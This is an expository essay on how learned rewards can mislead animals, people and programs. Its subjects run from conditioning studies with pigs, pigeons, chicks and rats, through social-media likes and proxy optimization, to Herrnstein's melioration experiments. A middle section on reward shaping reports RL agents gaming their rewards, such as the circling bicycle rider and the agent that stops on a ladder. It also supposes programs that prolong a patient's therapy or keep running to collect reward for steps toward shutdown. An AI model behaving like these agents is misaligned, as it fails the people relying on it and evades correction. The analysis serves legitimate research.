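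Slow extinction is no better an explanation. If the pigs were merely slow to give up a useless action, they should have started badly and improved, but they started well and deteriorated. Intermittent reward is a more promising explanation, but it should have strengthened depositing, the action that produced food. Animals that get food for an action only some of the time usually take longer to give up when the food stops, because they are used to runs of failures. The pigs got no food for most of the coins they carried, and the raccoon became much worse when it had to deposit two coins instead of one. At most, rubbing may have gained some strength by accident, because food did follow it whenever the raccoon finally let go, but a quick deposit should have gained more.

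The Brelands themselves explained the behaviour by instinct, since raccoons rub and rinse crayfish and pigs root for their food. They used the term *instinctive drift* for the way learned behaviour shifts towards what a species naturally does to get food, even when this delays or prevents the food. Chickens in another exhibit support this explanation. They learned to peck a plastic capsule off a slide so that it reached a customer, and did so without trouble while the trainers set the capsules down by hand. Once capsules came rolling towards them, at least a fifth of the birds failed because they began dragging capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor, as a chicken would with a seed pod or an insect. Some pulled in more than half of their capsules, losing the food each time.

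These are trainers' reports, selected from many failures, and most give no counts. They also don't explain why four chickens in five mastered the capsules, even though those chickens presumably had the same instincts as the ones that failed.

### Pigeons that peck away their food

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, for a few seconds before giving a pigeon some grain. The grain came whatever the pigeon did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* recounts that 68 of 70 pigeons nevertheless pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. A year later Williams and Williams added a rule that pecking the key turned off the light and cancelled the grain.

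Most of their pigeons kept pecking, though less than before. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) report in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that only one collected more than 90 per cent of the food. Their simulated pigeons, built to match the other birds, lost almost half of the 50 rewards in each session and did not improve with practice.

The strength of the effect is uncertain. In 2006 Sanabria and colleagues repeated the test with twelve pigeons and reported, in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, that the rule almost eliminated pecking, leaving an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. Their experiment differed from the earlier one in that the key stayed lit after a peck and the birds had already had some training with the key or with pecking for food. Still, their result means we can't assume that the rule generally fails to curb pigeons' pecking.

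The puzzle about the accurate predictor looks different in this experiment, because the light never stops predicting food. Whenever the pigeon doesn't peck, food follows the light, and the light becomes more attractive. Suppose the food is worth 16 and the bird pecks on a share p of the trials. The light is then worth 16(1 − p) on average. Suppose also that the light's value determines how often the bird pecks, so that p = V(light)/16. Then p = 1 − p, so the bird pecks on half the trials and loses half its food, even though it predicts the light's average value exactly. The figure of one half depends on this rule, but pecking settles above zero under any smooth rule by which a valuable light draws some pecks and a worthless one draws none.

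A learner that kept separate estimates for pecking (0) and holding back (16) would soon stop pecking. Lesaint and colleagues simulated pigeons with a program that has two parts. One part plans, and learns that pecking cancels the food. The other attaches a value to each object, such as the key or the food tray, and makes any action directed at a valuable object more likely. The program adds the outputs of the two parts using fixed weights. The simulated bird stops pecking, like Sanabria's pigeons, when planning has the larger weight, and keeps pecking when object value does. Lesaint and colleagues set the weights by hand to match each experiment, so the match shows only that a difference between birds could explain the conflicting results.

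Further experiments fit the idea that the pigeons know more than their pecking suggests. Williams and Williams lit a second key along with the first, and pecking the second key had no effect. The pigeons moved their pecking to this harmless key, and soon switched when the experimenters swapped the two. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red key, on which pecking cancelled the food, with a white key, on which it made no difference. They gave about equal amounts of food with each. The pigeons were sensitive to the cancelling rule even though it did not stop them from pecking.

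Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that the first pecks were brief whatever the training. Changing what the pecks earned altered the number of long pecks but not brief ones. They proposed that brief pecks belong to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that food strengthens them directly, whether or not they produced it. Instinct therefore explains the form of the action, which continues because the light correctly predicts food. This would also explain why the pigs did worse with practice, since every successful deposit linked the coin more closely with food. Hunger would make the problem worse by making food, and so the coin, more attractive.

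### Chicks that had to walk away

In all these cases an animal treated a sign of food as if it were food. *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) tested approach to the food itself. Forty hungry chicks, a few days old, had learned to eat from a cup. Hershberger then put them in a straight alley where a device moved the cup whenever the chick moved. For half of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so a step of one centimetre towards the cup widened the gap by one centimetre, and a step away closed it by the same amount. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but more slowly. In some groups the walls moved with the cup.

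Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. The table gives the share of trials on which the chicks succeeded.

| What moved | Twice as far as the chick | Half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and surroundings | 22 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Cup alone | 35 per cent | 99 per cent |

The chicks that had to walk away missed between two thirds and four fifths of their meals in the alley. Some ran so fast that they fell over, so they were not too weak or too frightened to run. When Hershberger switched off the device, the same birds reached the food on 97 to 100 per cent of trials.

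Every small step away from the cup immediately brought it closer, so a hill-climber that tried a step in each direction and kept the better one would have solved the problem. The chicks were therefore not stuck at a local optimum. They did move both ways at times, but the direction in which they corrected an error seems to have been fixed. In Hershberger's account, a chick selects something to approach, and its legs work automatically to make that thing loom larger. It does not choose muscle movements and then see what they achieve. This automatic correction reduces the distance in a normal alley, but in the reversed alley it increases the error, which calls for a further correction in the same wrong direction.

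Practice at first helped the chicks for which only the cup moved, but then it made them worse. They learned to go to a piece of glitter tape that marked the spot where they and the cup would meet, then turn and eat. As they became more skilled, they started to turn in anticipation, before they reached the tape. Once a chick faced the cup, it chased the cup away. By the ninth day this group was doing worse than the chicks whose whole surroundings moved.

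One bird, Chick No. 3, did learn to reach the food. It faced the side wall with its head up, sidestepped until the tape above the cup was straight in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup like the others, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. It had learned to keep the food out of sight, but the urge to approach it remained. The pigeons that moved their pecks to a harmless key had found a similar solution.

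### Rats that go to the lever and rats that go to the tray

An animal can approach a sign of reward without losing any of the reward. In a common experiment with rats, a lever slides out of the wall for a few seconds, and then a food pellet drops into a tray whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and engage with it more and more avidly. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait. Both groups learn that the lever predicts food, and both get every pellet.

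In 2011 Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of both kinds of rat. In sign-trackers the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever, as the prediction-error formula requires, but in goal-trackers the response to the food persisted throughout training. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* treats this as a challenge to the view that dopamine carries only a prediction error, since animals that had learned the same relation should show the same shift. In related work, drugs that block dopamine prevented rats from learning to approach the lever but not the tray. *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* concludes that dopamine is needed to make a cue attractive, but not necessarily to make it predictive. Berridge and Robinson draw the same distinction when they separate wanting from other effects of reward.

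The contrast is probably less sharp than it first seemed. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* reports that blocking D1 dopamine receptors impaired learning to approach both the lever and the food tray, while D2 receptors mattered only for learning to approach the lever. These tests used a lever to draw rats to the cue and a click to send them to the tray, so they compared cues more than types of rat. A modified version of the formula is also compatible with Flagel's result. In the model of Lesaint and colleagues, dopamine carries the error signal for the part that assigns value to objects, and a goal-tracker finds the tray mainly by planning.

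If sign-tracking and persistent pecking have the same cause, a rat's behaviour at the lever shows how the rat might fail when approaching the sign becomes a disadvantage. The rats also show why four chickens in five could manage the capsules, since individuals can learn the same prediction but differ in how strongly the sign attracts them.

### Paying a program for progress

The designer of a computer program can create a similar problem. A program rewarded only at the end of a long task may almost never get there by chance, which leaves it little to learn from. Designers therefore often add small bonuses for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm did this in 1998 with a program meant to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. As Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) recount in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the program got a bonus for moving closer to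 the goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on the part of each lap that brought it nearer, and never completed the task.

Suppose, for example, that the rider starts 10 metres from the goal and moves one metre at a time. It gets a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away. Reaching the goal adds 20 and ends the ride. One lap takes the rider from 10 metres to 9, 8, 9 and back to 10. With γ at 0.99, circling forever is worth 50.5 and riding straight to the goal is worth 27.8. With γ at 0.9, the figures are 5.5 and 14.3, so riding to the goal is better. A far-sighted learner therefore circles where a short-sighted one would finish the ride. Short-sightedness probably harmed the starving rats, but for the far-sighted rider circling is the best policy by its own reward, so a better search would not stop it.

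Ng, Harada and Russell found the cure in 1999. They let the designer choose any function Φ (phi), called a potential, that gives a number to each situation, and they defined the bonus for moving from s to s′ as

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so Φ is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Simple bonus | Bonus from potential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres to 9 | 1 | 1.09 |
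| 9 metres to 8 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 8 metres to 9 | 0 | −0.91 |
| 9 metres to 10 | 0 | −0.90 |
| One lap, discounted | 1.99 | 0.39 |
| Circling forever, discounted | 50.5 | 10 |
| Straight to the goal, discounted | 9.6 | 10 |

With the second kind of bonus, circling and riding to the goal both earn 10, so the 20 at the goal decides between them. The theorem holds because the bonuses cancel. Their discounted sum is

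[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Here the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so does every later pair. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that Φ is zero where the task ends, or that the task never ends and discounting shrinks the last term to nothing. This amount depends only on the starting point, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus on steps without this form will lead to the wrong policy in some environment.

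The theorem concerns the best policy and doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it. A badly chosen Φ can still leave a hill-climbing learner stuck for a long time, while a good one can speed up learning a great deal. The best choice of Φ would be V, the reward still to come.

With V in place of Φ, the bonus becomes γV(s′) − V(s), which is the prediction error without r. This is the term that made the light rewarding. In a learner that follows the formula, a learned reinforcer is therefore a fairly safe bonus. The learner gains 16 when the light comes on and loses 16 if the light leads to nothing, which is why every row in the table of foodless trials adds up to zero. Trouble starts when a learner is rewarded for reaching a valuable situation and loses nothing for leaving it. The simple bicycle bonus worked this way, as does the part of Lesaint's simulated pigeon that favours any action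 directed at a valuable key, whatever the action leads to.

### Scoring means as ends

Marklund and colleagues study what happens when the reward itself includes V. A designer may add V on purpose to speed up learning, or a program may learn it from people's judgements. Their example has three situations. In the common one, the reward is 0, and the learner can stay or try to move on, which works with a small probability ε (epsilon) at each step. Success takes the learner to the second situation, the means, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or go on to the third, the end, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common situation.

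With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a learner that always moves on spends about 100 steps waiting, one step at the means and one at the end. It earns 999 in 102 steps, or about 9.8 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the designer mistakenly scores the means at +50, a twentieth of the end. Staying at the means appears to earn 50 per step, while the full cycle appears to earn 1,050 in 102 steps, or about 10.3 per step. The learner therefore stays at the means forever and does as badly as possible by the true reward. Even a score of 10 would be enough to keep it there. The end is worth a hundred times as much, but the learner can visit it only about once in a hundred steps, whereas it can collect the score at the means on every step.

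Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a mixture, (1 − β)r + βV, where β (beta) is the share of value V mixed into the reward r. Because V measures reward still to come, it is high at the means. In this example, if V is set to 0 in the common situation, it is about 979 at the means and 990 at the end, so a β of 1.2 per cent is enough to keep the learner at the means. They prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst one under the true reward once M is large enough and ε small enough.

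The mixture can arise even in a careful design when a program learns its reward from people's choices between short clips. The usual method assumes that people compare only the reward inside each clip. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider where a clip ends, and prefer clips that end in a promising position. They prove that the usual method will then learn V, up to a constant, instead of the reward if the clips are single steps from the same starting point and there are enough of them to link all the situations. Longer clips give a mixture of the reward and V. In the three-situation example, a learner trained on single steps picks the worst policy even when M is only slightly above 1.

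This plausibly explains why the program stopped at the top of a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It could reach the top rung easily and stay there indefinitely, whereas finishing the level ended the game. Marklund and colleagues also discuss *Private Eye*, a game in which the program had to jump up to a window to catch a suspect. It moved left and right below the window instead, collecting learned reward. They do not count everything it did as the same error, because it sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that it also received learned reward for almost catching the suspect.

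Their other cases are hypothetical. A program that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from therapists' transcripts that it is good when a patient resists for a minute the urge to wash their hands. A cured patient leaves, so the program would earn more reward by prompting one-minute successes forever than by building up to longer ones. A program that should shut itself down might keep running to take more steps towards shutdown if it earned reward for those steps.

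The theorem about small errors covers only the three-situation example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a learner can reach a high reward only rarely but can easily return to a promising position that gives little reward itself. They also cite work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on the advantage, another quantity that a program might learn in place of reward. The advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, so the best action scores 0 and every other action scores less. Using it as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because the learner would receive a negative reward for every step it waited at the means. But in Knox's tests, when the program had learned the advantage only approximately, learners that maximised it did poorly.

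## Likes, karma and status

The chimpanzees that John Wolfe trained could exchange their chips for grapes. People go to some trouble to get likes on Instagram and upvotes on forums, even though they can't directly exchange them for anything. Some forums also display the total votes a user has received, which Reddit calls karma. If these scores are learned reinforcers, people should change their behavior when the supply of points changes. It is harder to measure whether they lose anything by doing so.

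### Posting sooner when likes come faster

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) applies to social media a theory about how fast a rat should press a lever. Pressing faster takes more effort but brings the next reward sooner. When rewards have been plentiful, the rat loses more by waiting, so it should press sooner. The paper treats each post as a lever press and the likes it receives as the reward.

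In a simple version, let τ (tau) be the time between posts, C a person's sensitivity to effort and R̄ the average rate of likes. If the effort costs C/τ and the waiting costs R̄τ, the total cost is lowest when

τ = √(C/R̄)

When likes come four times as fast, the best gap between posts is half as long. The simulated user in the full model keeps a running estimate of R̄ and uses a prediction error to adjust the gap after each post, rather than solving this equation.

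The team tested the model on more than a million posts by about 4,000 people. Roughly half the people used Instagram. The others posted photographs on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where they had less chance of making money from popularity. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the model described the timing of posts better than a rival model in which people ignore likes and keep to their own average pace. When the estimated rate of likes was high, the gap between posts was 18 per cent (about eight hours) shorter on Instagram, and 8, 16 and 18 per cent shorter on the three forums. The simple formula implies that a 1 per cent rise in the rate of likes should shorten the gap by 0.5 per cent, but the measured effects were smaller, ranging from 0.18 to 0.41 per cent.

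These data can't rule out other causes. A gardener may post more in June because the roses are out, and get more likes for the same reason. So the team also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The participants believed the likes came from other users, but the experimenters set the numbers, giving 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce, which shows that likes affect how fast people post, at least over 25 minutes.

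Likes don't affect everyone equally. Lindström and colleagues sorted the users of all four sites into four groups by their estimated learning rate and sensitivity to effort, and one group hardly responded to likes. Instagram users with many followers also seemed to get less out of each additional like.

None of this shows harm. Someone who posts more when likes are plentiful will collect more likes, which is sensible if likes are what they want. Lindström and colleagues say their data don't show whether heavy use is harmful or addictive.

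### Outrage that earns likes

Harm is easier to see if likes change what people say. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court in 2018. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had removed by force from an overbooked plane. The researchers used a program trained on 26,000 labelled tweets to identify which of the collected tweets expressed moral outrage.

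When users got twice as many likes and shares as usual for expressing outrage, they expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on their next day of tweeting. This estimate adjusts for how often they tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets got. The effect is small, but it may have been larger when users were newer to Twitter. People with a longer history on the site responded less, as one would expect if they had already learned what their followers like.

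The team also tested whether people responded to feedback that was better or worse than expected (a prediction error), which is a more specific sign of reward learning. In both groups, people expressed more outrage after getting more feedback than their average for the previous week. After getting less than that average, only the Kavanaugh group expressed less outrage, so only that group fully fit the prediction-error account.

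In two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 240 people in total, positive feedback also led participants to express more outrage. But people in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage and were less sensitive to feedback, which suggests that they were copying those around them. According to the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, the senior author, Molly Crockett, blames a business model that rewards whatever keeps users engaged.

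Other evidence suggests that outrage does get a bigger response. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that political messages spread further when they use moral and emotional language. A 2025 replication and meta-analysis confirmed this, with an increase of about 13 per cent. It did not test whether people learn from the response to their posts. But if outrage brings more likes than calmer posts would, a person who drifts towards it has found a good way to get likes and isn't stuck at a local optimum. Any harm is to things that likes don't measure.

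One of those things could be the person's own mood. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* reports that the same people felt more outrage when they used Twitter than when they did not, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This does not prove that Twitter made them angry, since people may also be more likely to open Twitter when they are already angry. Outrage is also not always bad for the person who feels it, because it can move people to act together against an injustice.

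### Approval that fails to reinforce

The evidence on hate speech is less clear. Joseph Walther's social approval theory holds that people post hate online mainly to win praise from like-minded readers, and less to hurt their targets. If so, upvotes on a hateful message should lead to more hate. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) checked this against 110 million messages from Parler, a social network used mostly by American conservatives. The messages date from 2018 to 2021, when Parler did very little to moderate hate speech.

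When a hateful post received more upvotes, the user's next post tended to contain less hate, but their posts over the following week tended to contain more. The pattern for comments was similar, with less hate in the next comment and more toxic language over the next week and month. Markowitz and Taylor suggest that users may not have seen all their upvotes before they posted again. That could explain finding no change in the next post, but not a decrease in hate. Users who did see their upvotes may have eased off for a while, as the chimpanzee Moos did when Wolfe gave him 30 chips before a session.

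Results from other networks conflict. Markowitz and Taylor describe a study of Gab in which likes on hateful posts did not predict how toxic the user would be in the next post or over the next three months. Another study found that likes on X preceded more hate.

*Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) reports that some Reddit users became more toxic after a large ban, and that their toxicity stayed level for seven months even though the community did not support it. If approval had been sustaining this behaviour, the behaviour should have faded. These users may have been trolls, for whom other people's anger is the reward. Lindström and colleagues mention a related result, in which people wrote worse posts after getting bad ratings, although a simple learner would have improved.

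So votes seem to affect how often people post more reliably than they affect what people post. These studies all measured votes on individual messages, so they don't show whether people also work to raise their karma total. An experiment could test this by hiding the total from randomly chosen users while still showing them the votes on each post.

### Is the wish for approval innate?

Likes and karma are too recent for people to have evolved to value them, so people must have learned to value the numbers. It is disputed whether the approval that the numbers stand for is an innate reward or another learned one.

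Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's motivation system for its bearing on AI safety, argues in *Valence & Liking / Admiring* that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He contrasts this with "convergent learning", in which people everywhere learn to want approval because it brings them good things. His evidence is that the desire appears early and reliably, that its strength varies from person to person, and that people can't stop caring about approval even when nothing else depends on it. He also points to sociopaths who often seek pity. Pity brings favours but not admiration, so these people may show how someone behaves socially when approval is only a means to something else.

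In 2025 he added an argument based on timing. He claimed that people want a thing either because it regularly comes just before an innate reward, within a second or so, or because they consciously have a further goal in mind. People who enjoy praise are not usually thinking about its long-term benefits, so he concluded that praise must trigger an innate reward directly.

I would not be surprised if he were right, but the evidence is weaker than his confidence suggests.

 

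Babies could learn to value approval very early, because people smile at them while feeding them. Learned reinforcement could also explain why people care about approval that leads to nothing, at least for a time, just as the mice still pressed for a cue light after a month. The argument from timing depends on Byrnes's view of how the brain assigns credit. Under the prediction-error formula, value can pass back along a chain of signs, so praise could become rewarding without an innate reward a second later and without any conscious plan.

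Byrnes has since changed his mind about much of the essay. He used to think that we care more about approval from people we admire, and now thinks that we care more about approval from people who seem important to us. Since 2025 he has written about "Approval Reward", an innate drive that also leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms. He now advises readers to skip the essay, though he is more confident than ever that a drive like this exists.

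The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that approval, like money, becomes reinforcing because it accompanies many other rewards. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that people genetically inherit motives specialised for dealing with rules, and proposes a cultural explanation. Her view still allows for an innate liking for approval, through which people could learn whatever norms surround them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history. That could be true whether or not the liking for approval is innate.

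Giving people approval that never leads to anything else could show whether approval is a learned or an innate reinforcer, because only a learned one should slowly lose its value. But approval would still lead to other rewards in the rest of their lives, which could maintain a learned value.

Twin studies could also help, but only if they compared approval with other rewards. If the wish for approval is innate, its strength should depend partly on genes. But genes could also make some people faster learners in general, who would respond more to any learned reinforcer, including money. Genetic differences that affected the response to approval but not to money would be better evidence for Byrnes's view. If people responded more strongly to approval when it had brought them more benefits in childhood, that would favour learning as the explanation.

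### Never satisfied for long

Byrnes also suggests that people may get used to being liked, so that only more approval than usual feels good. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to ask why a learner might benefit from a reward that wears off like this. Their simulated agents looked for food on a grid and learned from the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

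Here r is the reward from the environment, which is 1 at the food and 0 on an empty square. Q is the agent's current prediction for the action it has just taken, and ρ (rho) is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1. The second term makes the agent get used to what it has, and the third compares its reward with ρ.

Dubey and colleagues tuned each type of agent separately and counted how much reward r it collected in its lifetime, on average.

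| Environment | Plain reward only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, food stays in place | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, food moves now and then | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, food hard to find | very little | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. Every empty square it visits gives it −ρ, so squares it hasn't tried, which still have a value of 0, look better. The comparison doesn't change which policy is best, because in a task without an end, subtracting the same amount from every step lowers the return of all policies equally.

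The advantage is larger when the food moves, because an agent with only the plain reward is slow to leave the old place. With γ at 0.99, it values a square that gives 1 on every step at 100. If the food disappears and α is 0.1, that estimate falls by only a thousandth on each step the agent waits there, and takes about 690 steps to halve. An agent that compares its reward with an aspiration of 0.95 gains only 0.05 per step from the food, so it values the square at 5. Once the food is gone, it receives −0.95 per step, and its estimate falls to zero in about 50 steps.

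Dubey and colleagues treat f as a rough measure of the agent's happiness, though they acknowledge this is simplistic. By that measure, the agents that found the most food were moderately unhappy along the way. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 is happier because it receives 0.1 on every empty square, but this gives it little reason to move on, so it will probably never find the food.

High aspirations cause a different problem. On the large grid, an agent that reached the food was sent back to a place without any. The comparing agent had visited such places so often that it valued them very negatively, and it began to avoid the food so as not to be sent back. In one run, it took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding the expectation term prevented this, because the term rewards an agent when an empty square turns out better than it expected. In a simplified version of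 the task, lowering the aspiration by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life also helped, raising the average from 132 to 145. Agents with these rewards also did badly when many options were nearly the same, because they stayed dissatisfied without finding anything better.

These simulations show that such a reward can be useful, but they do not show that evolution gave it to people for this reason. They are consistent with the finding that Instagram users with many followers got less from each like. Getting used to likes could help a person leave a site that has stopped being rewarding, but a person who compares themselves with ever more popular users might never feel they have enough.

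### When the score replaces the value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for a change in what a person cares about. Someone whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions based on that number. For example, a person who joined a forum to understand a subject might end up choosing topics by how many votes they will bring. Nguyen objects that the number distorts the values it replaces.

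Value capture goes further than working for a learned reinforcer, because the person may sincerely come to judge their success by the score. They could then succeed by this new standard while failing by their old one, which makes it unclear what would count as losing out by their own measure.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but thinks Nguyen has not shown exactly what. Every proxy leaves something out, so distortion alone can't be the problem. Proxies also help people make decisions when their real values are too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks under what conditions maximising a proxy makes things worse.

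He starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in which several features of the world matter, resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the features. In one of his examples, the true value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. On a forum, x could be how entertaining a writer's posts are and y how accurate they are, with votes depending only on x. The table shows what happens when a writer starts at 3 for both and keeps trying to get more votes.

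| Entertaining (x) | Accurate (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the writer has effort to spare, so the posts become more entertaining without becoming less accurate. After that, each gain in votes requires a loss of accuracy that outweighs it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in their model, whenever maximising a proxy such as votes converges, every feature the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible value.

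Chasing votes need not leave a writer worse off. A writer who starts at 2 for both features has a true value of 4, and chasing votes would eventually raise it to 4.25. Neth's condition for harm is that the proxy ignores a feature so important that losing it completely would be worse than the current situation, whatever else one gained. The first writer's case meets this condition, but the second writer's does not.

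The result describes where the process ends, but not how quickly it gets there. If doubling the feedback on outrage increases outrage by only 2 to 3 per cent, many Twitter users may still be far from the last row of the table. Neth thinks that people can often avoid the harm by pursuing a proxy only until things start to get worse, then looking for a better one. To do this, they need to know just whether the true value is rising or falling. But a person whose values have been captured may no longer be able to tell. If the writer has come to judge posts by their votes, the whole table will look like steady improvement.

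## People who pick the better-paying key and earn less

A writer who chases votes may or may not have lost anything, depending on what the writer now values. Experiments that pay cash avoid this problem, because the participants want to earn as much as they can and the experimenter can calculate how much more they could have earned. In several such experiments, most people kept choosing the option that paid more at that moment, and earned less overall as a result.

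### Two keys and a wait

In 1986 the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues put 17 volunteers, one at a time, in a booth with a light and two keys. When the light was on, pressing either key earned two cents. The volunteer then had to wait for the light to come back on. After 100 practice choices, each person had ten minutes to earn real money. The experimenters advised them to make as many choices as possible but didn't say what controlled the waits.

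The wait was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2. But the wait after either key also grew with the share of key-1 choices among the last ten. Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory*, gives a wait of 4 seconds for someone who always chose key 2 and 6 seconds for someone who always chose key 1. If r is the share of key-1 choices, from 0 to 1, the waits in seconds were therefore

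key 1: 2 + 4r

key 2: 4 + 4r

Each press of key 1 saves 2 seconds immediately but adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits, a total of 4 seconds. If we ignore the time spent pressing keys, a person who presses only key 2 for ten minutes makes 150 choices and earns $3, while a person who presses only key 1 makes 100 choices and earns $2.

Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) report in *Utility Maximization and Melioration* that none of the 17 people stuck to key 2. All but one chose key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40 per cent of them chose it at least nine times out of ten. Some people did further sessions, and their choices did not change systematically.

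A quick test of key 2 is discouraging because of the waits. Suppose a person has pressed key 1 for so long that every wait is 6 seconds, and then switches to key 2 for good.

| Choice after the change | Wait after key 2 | Wait that key 1 would have brought | Total time lost or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.0 s | 6.0 s | 2.0 s lost |
| 3rd | 7.2 s | 5.2 s | 4.8 s lost |
| 6th | 6.0 s | 4.0 s | 6.0 s lost |
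| 9th | 4.8 s | 2.8 s | 3.6 s lost |
| 11th | 4.0 s | 2.0 s | even |
| 12th | 4.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s gained |

The first five waits are longer than before, and the person has saved no time overall until the twelfth choice, more than a minute after the change. (Herrnstein counts the current choice as one of the ten, which makes the saving begin two choices sooner.) At every point, going back to key 1 would save 2 seconds immediately. Trying key 2 once is even more misleading. The person loses 2 seconds, and the next ten waits are each 0.4 seconds shorter, but those waits follow presses of key 1, so key 1 seems to be the cause.

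The volunteers chose badly because they judged the keys by the next wait, not because they were stuck at a local optimum. If someone keeps to a steady mixture of the two keys, the average wait is 4 + 2r, where r is the share of key 1, so every lasting increase in the share of key 2 shortens it. A hill-climber that compared long-run averages would reach the best policy by small steps, each of which improved the average. Looking only slightly further ahead would have been enough for the volunteers. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per choice, the ten later savings from one press of key 2 are worth about 2.3 seconds, which is more than the 2 seconds the press adds to the next wait.

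### The rule behind the choices

Herrnstein and his colleague William Vaughan called this way of choosing *melioration*. Their equation, as Zschache (2016) sets it out in *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, is

dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂)

Here p₁ is the share of choices that go to option 1, and v₁ and v₂ are the rewards obtained from each option divided by the time spent on it. The function f is smooth, always increasing, and zero when the two rates are equal. The share of option 1 therefore grows as long as v₁ is higher than v₂, and it stops changing when the rates are equal or when one option gets all the choices.

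In the two-key experiment, key 1 pays two cents every 4 seconds and key 2 pays two cents every 6 seconds when r is one half. When r is 1, the intervals lengthen to 6 and 8 seconds. Since v₁ is larger than v₂ at every r, the equation takes p₁ to 1, where earnings are lowest. The equation has no term for the effect of p₁ on v₁ and v₂, and that effect makes key 1 the worse choice.

Zschache turns the equation into a short program that keeps a running average of the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher average, but occasionally picks at random. Such a program finds the best option if each option's average reward depends only on the current choice. It would fail in the two-key experiment, and more random choices would not help, because they would mostly confirm that key 2 brings a longer wait. In the prediction-error formula, this program corresponds to setting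 γ to zero.

People often keep using both options. In Herrnstein's example, a tennis player whose opponent has come to the net can either lob the ball over the opponent or pass it to one side. A lob wins the point 90 per cent of the time when it is a surprise and 10 per cent when the opponent fully expects it. For a passing shot, the figures are 40 and 30 per cent. The opponent expects each shot in proportion to how often the player has recently used it.

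Almost everyone Herrnstein asked said they would use whichever shot was currently working better. That strategy leads a player to lob two thirds of the time, at which point both shots win about 37 per cent of points. A player who lobbed only 39 per cent of the time would win 44 per cent. Each extra lob makes all the others less surprising, so lobbing more than that would win fewer points overall. It is still tempting, because at that mixture a lob wins 59 per cent of the time and a passing shot only 34 per cent. Many people remained puzzled even after Herrnstein explained this.

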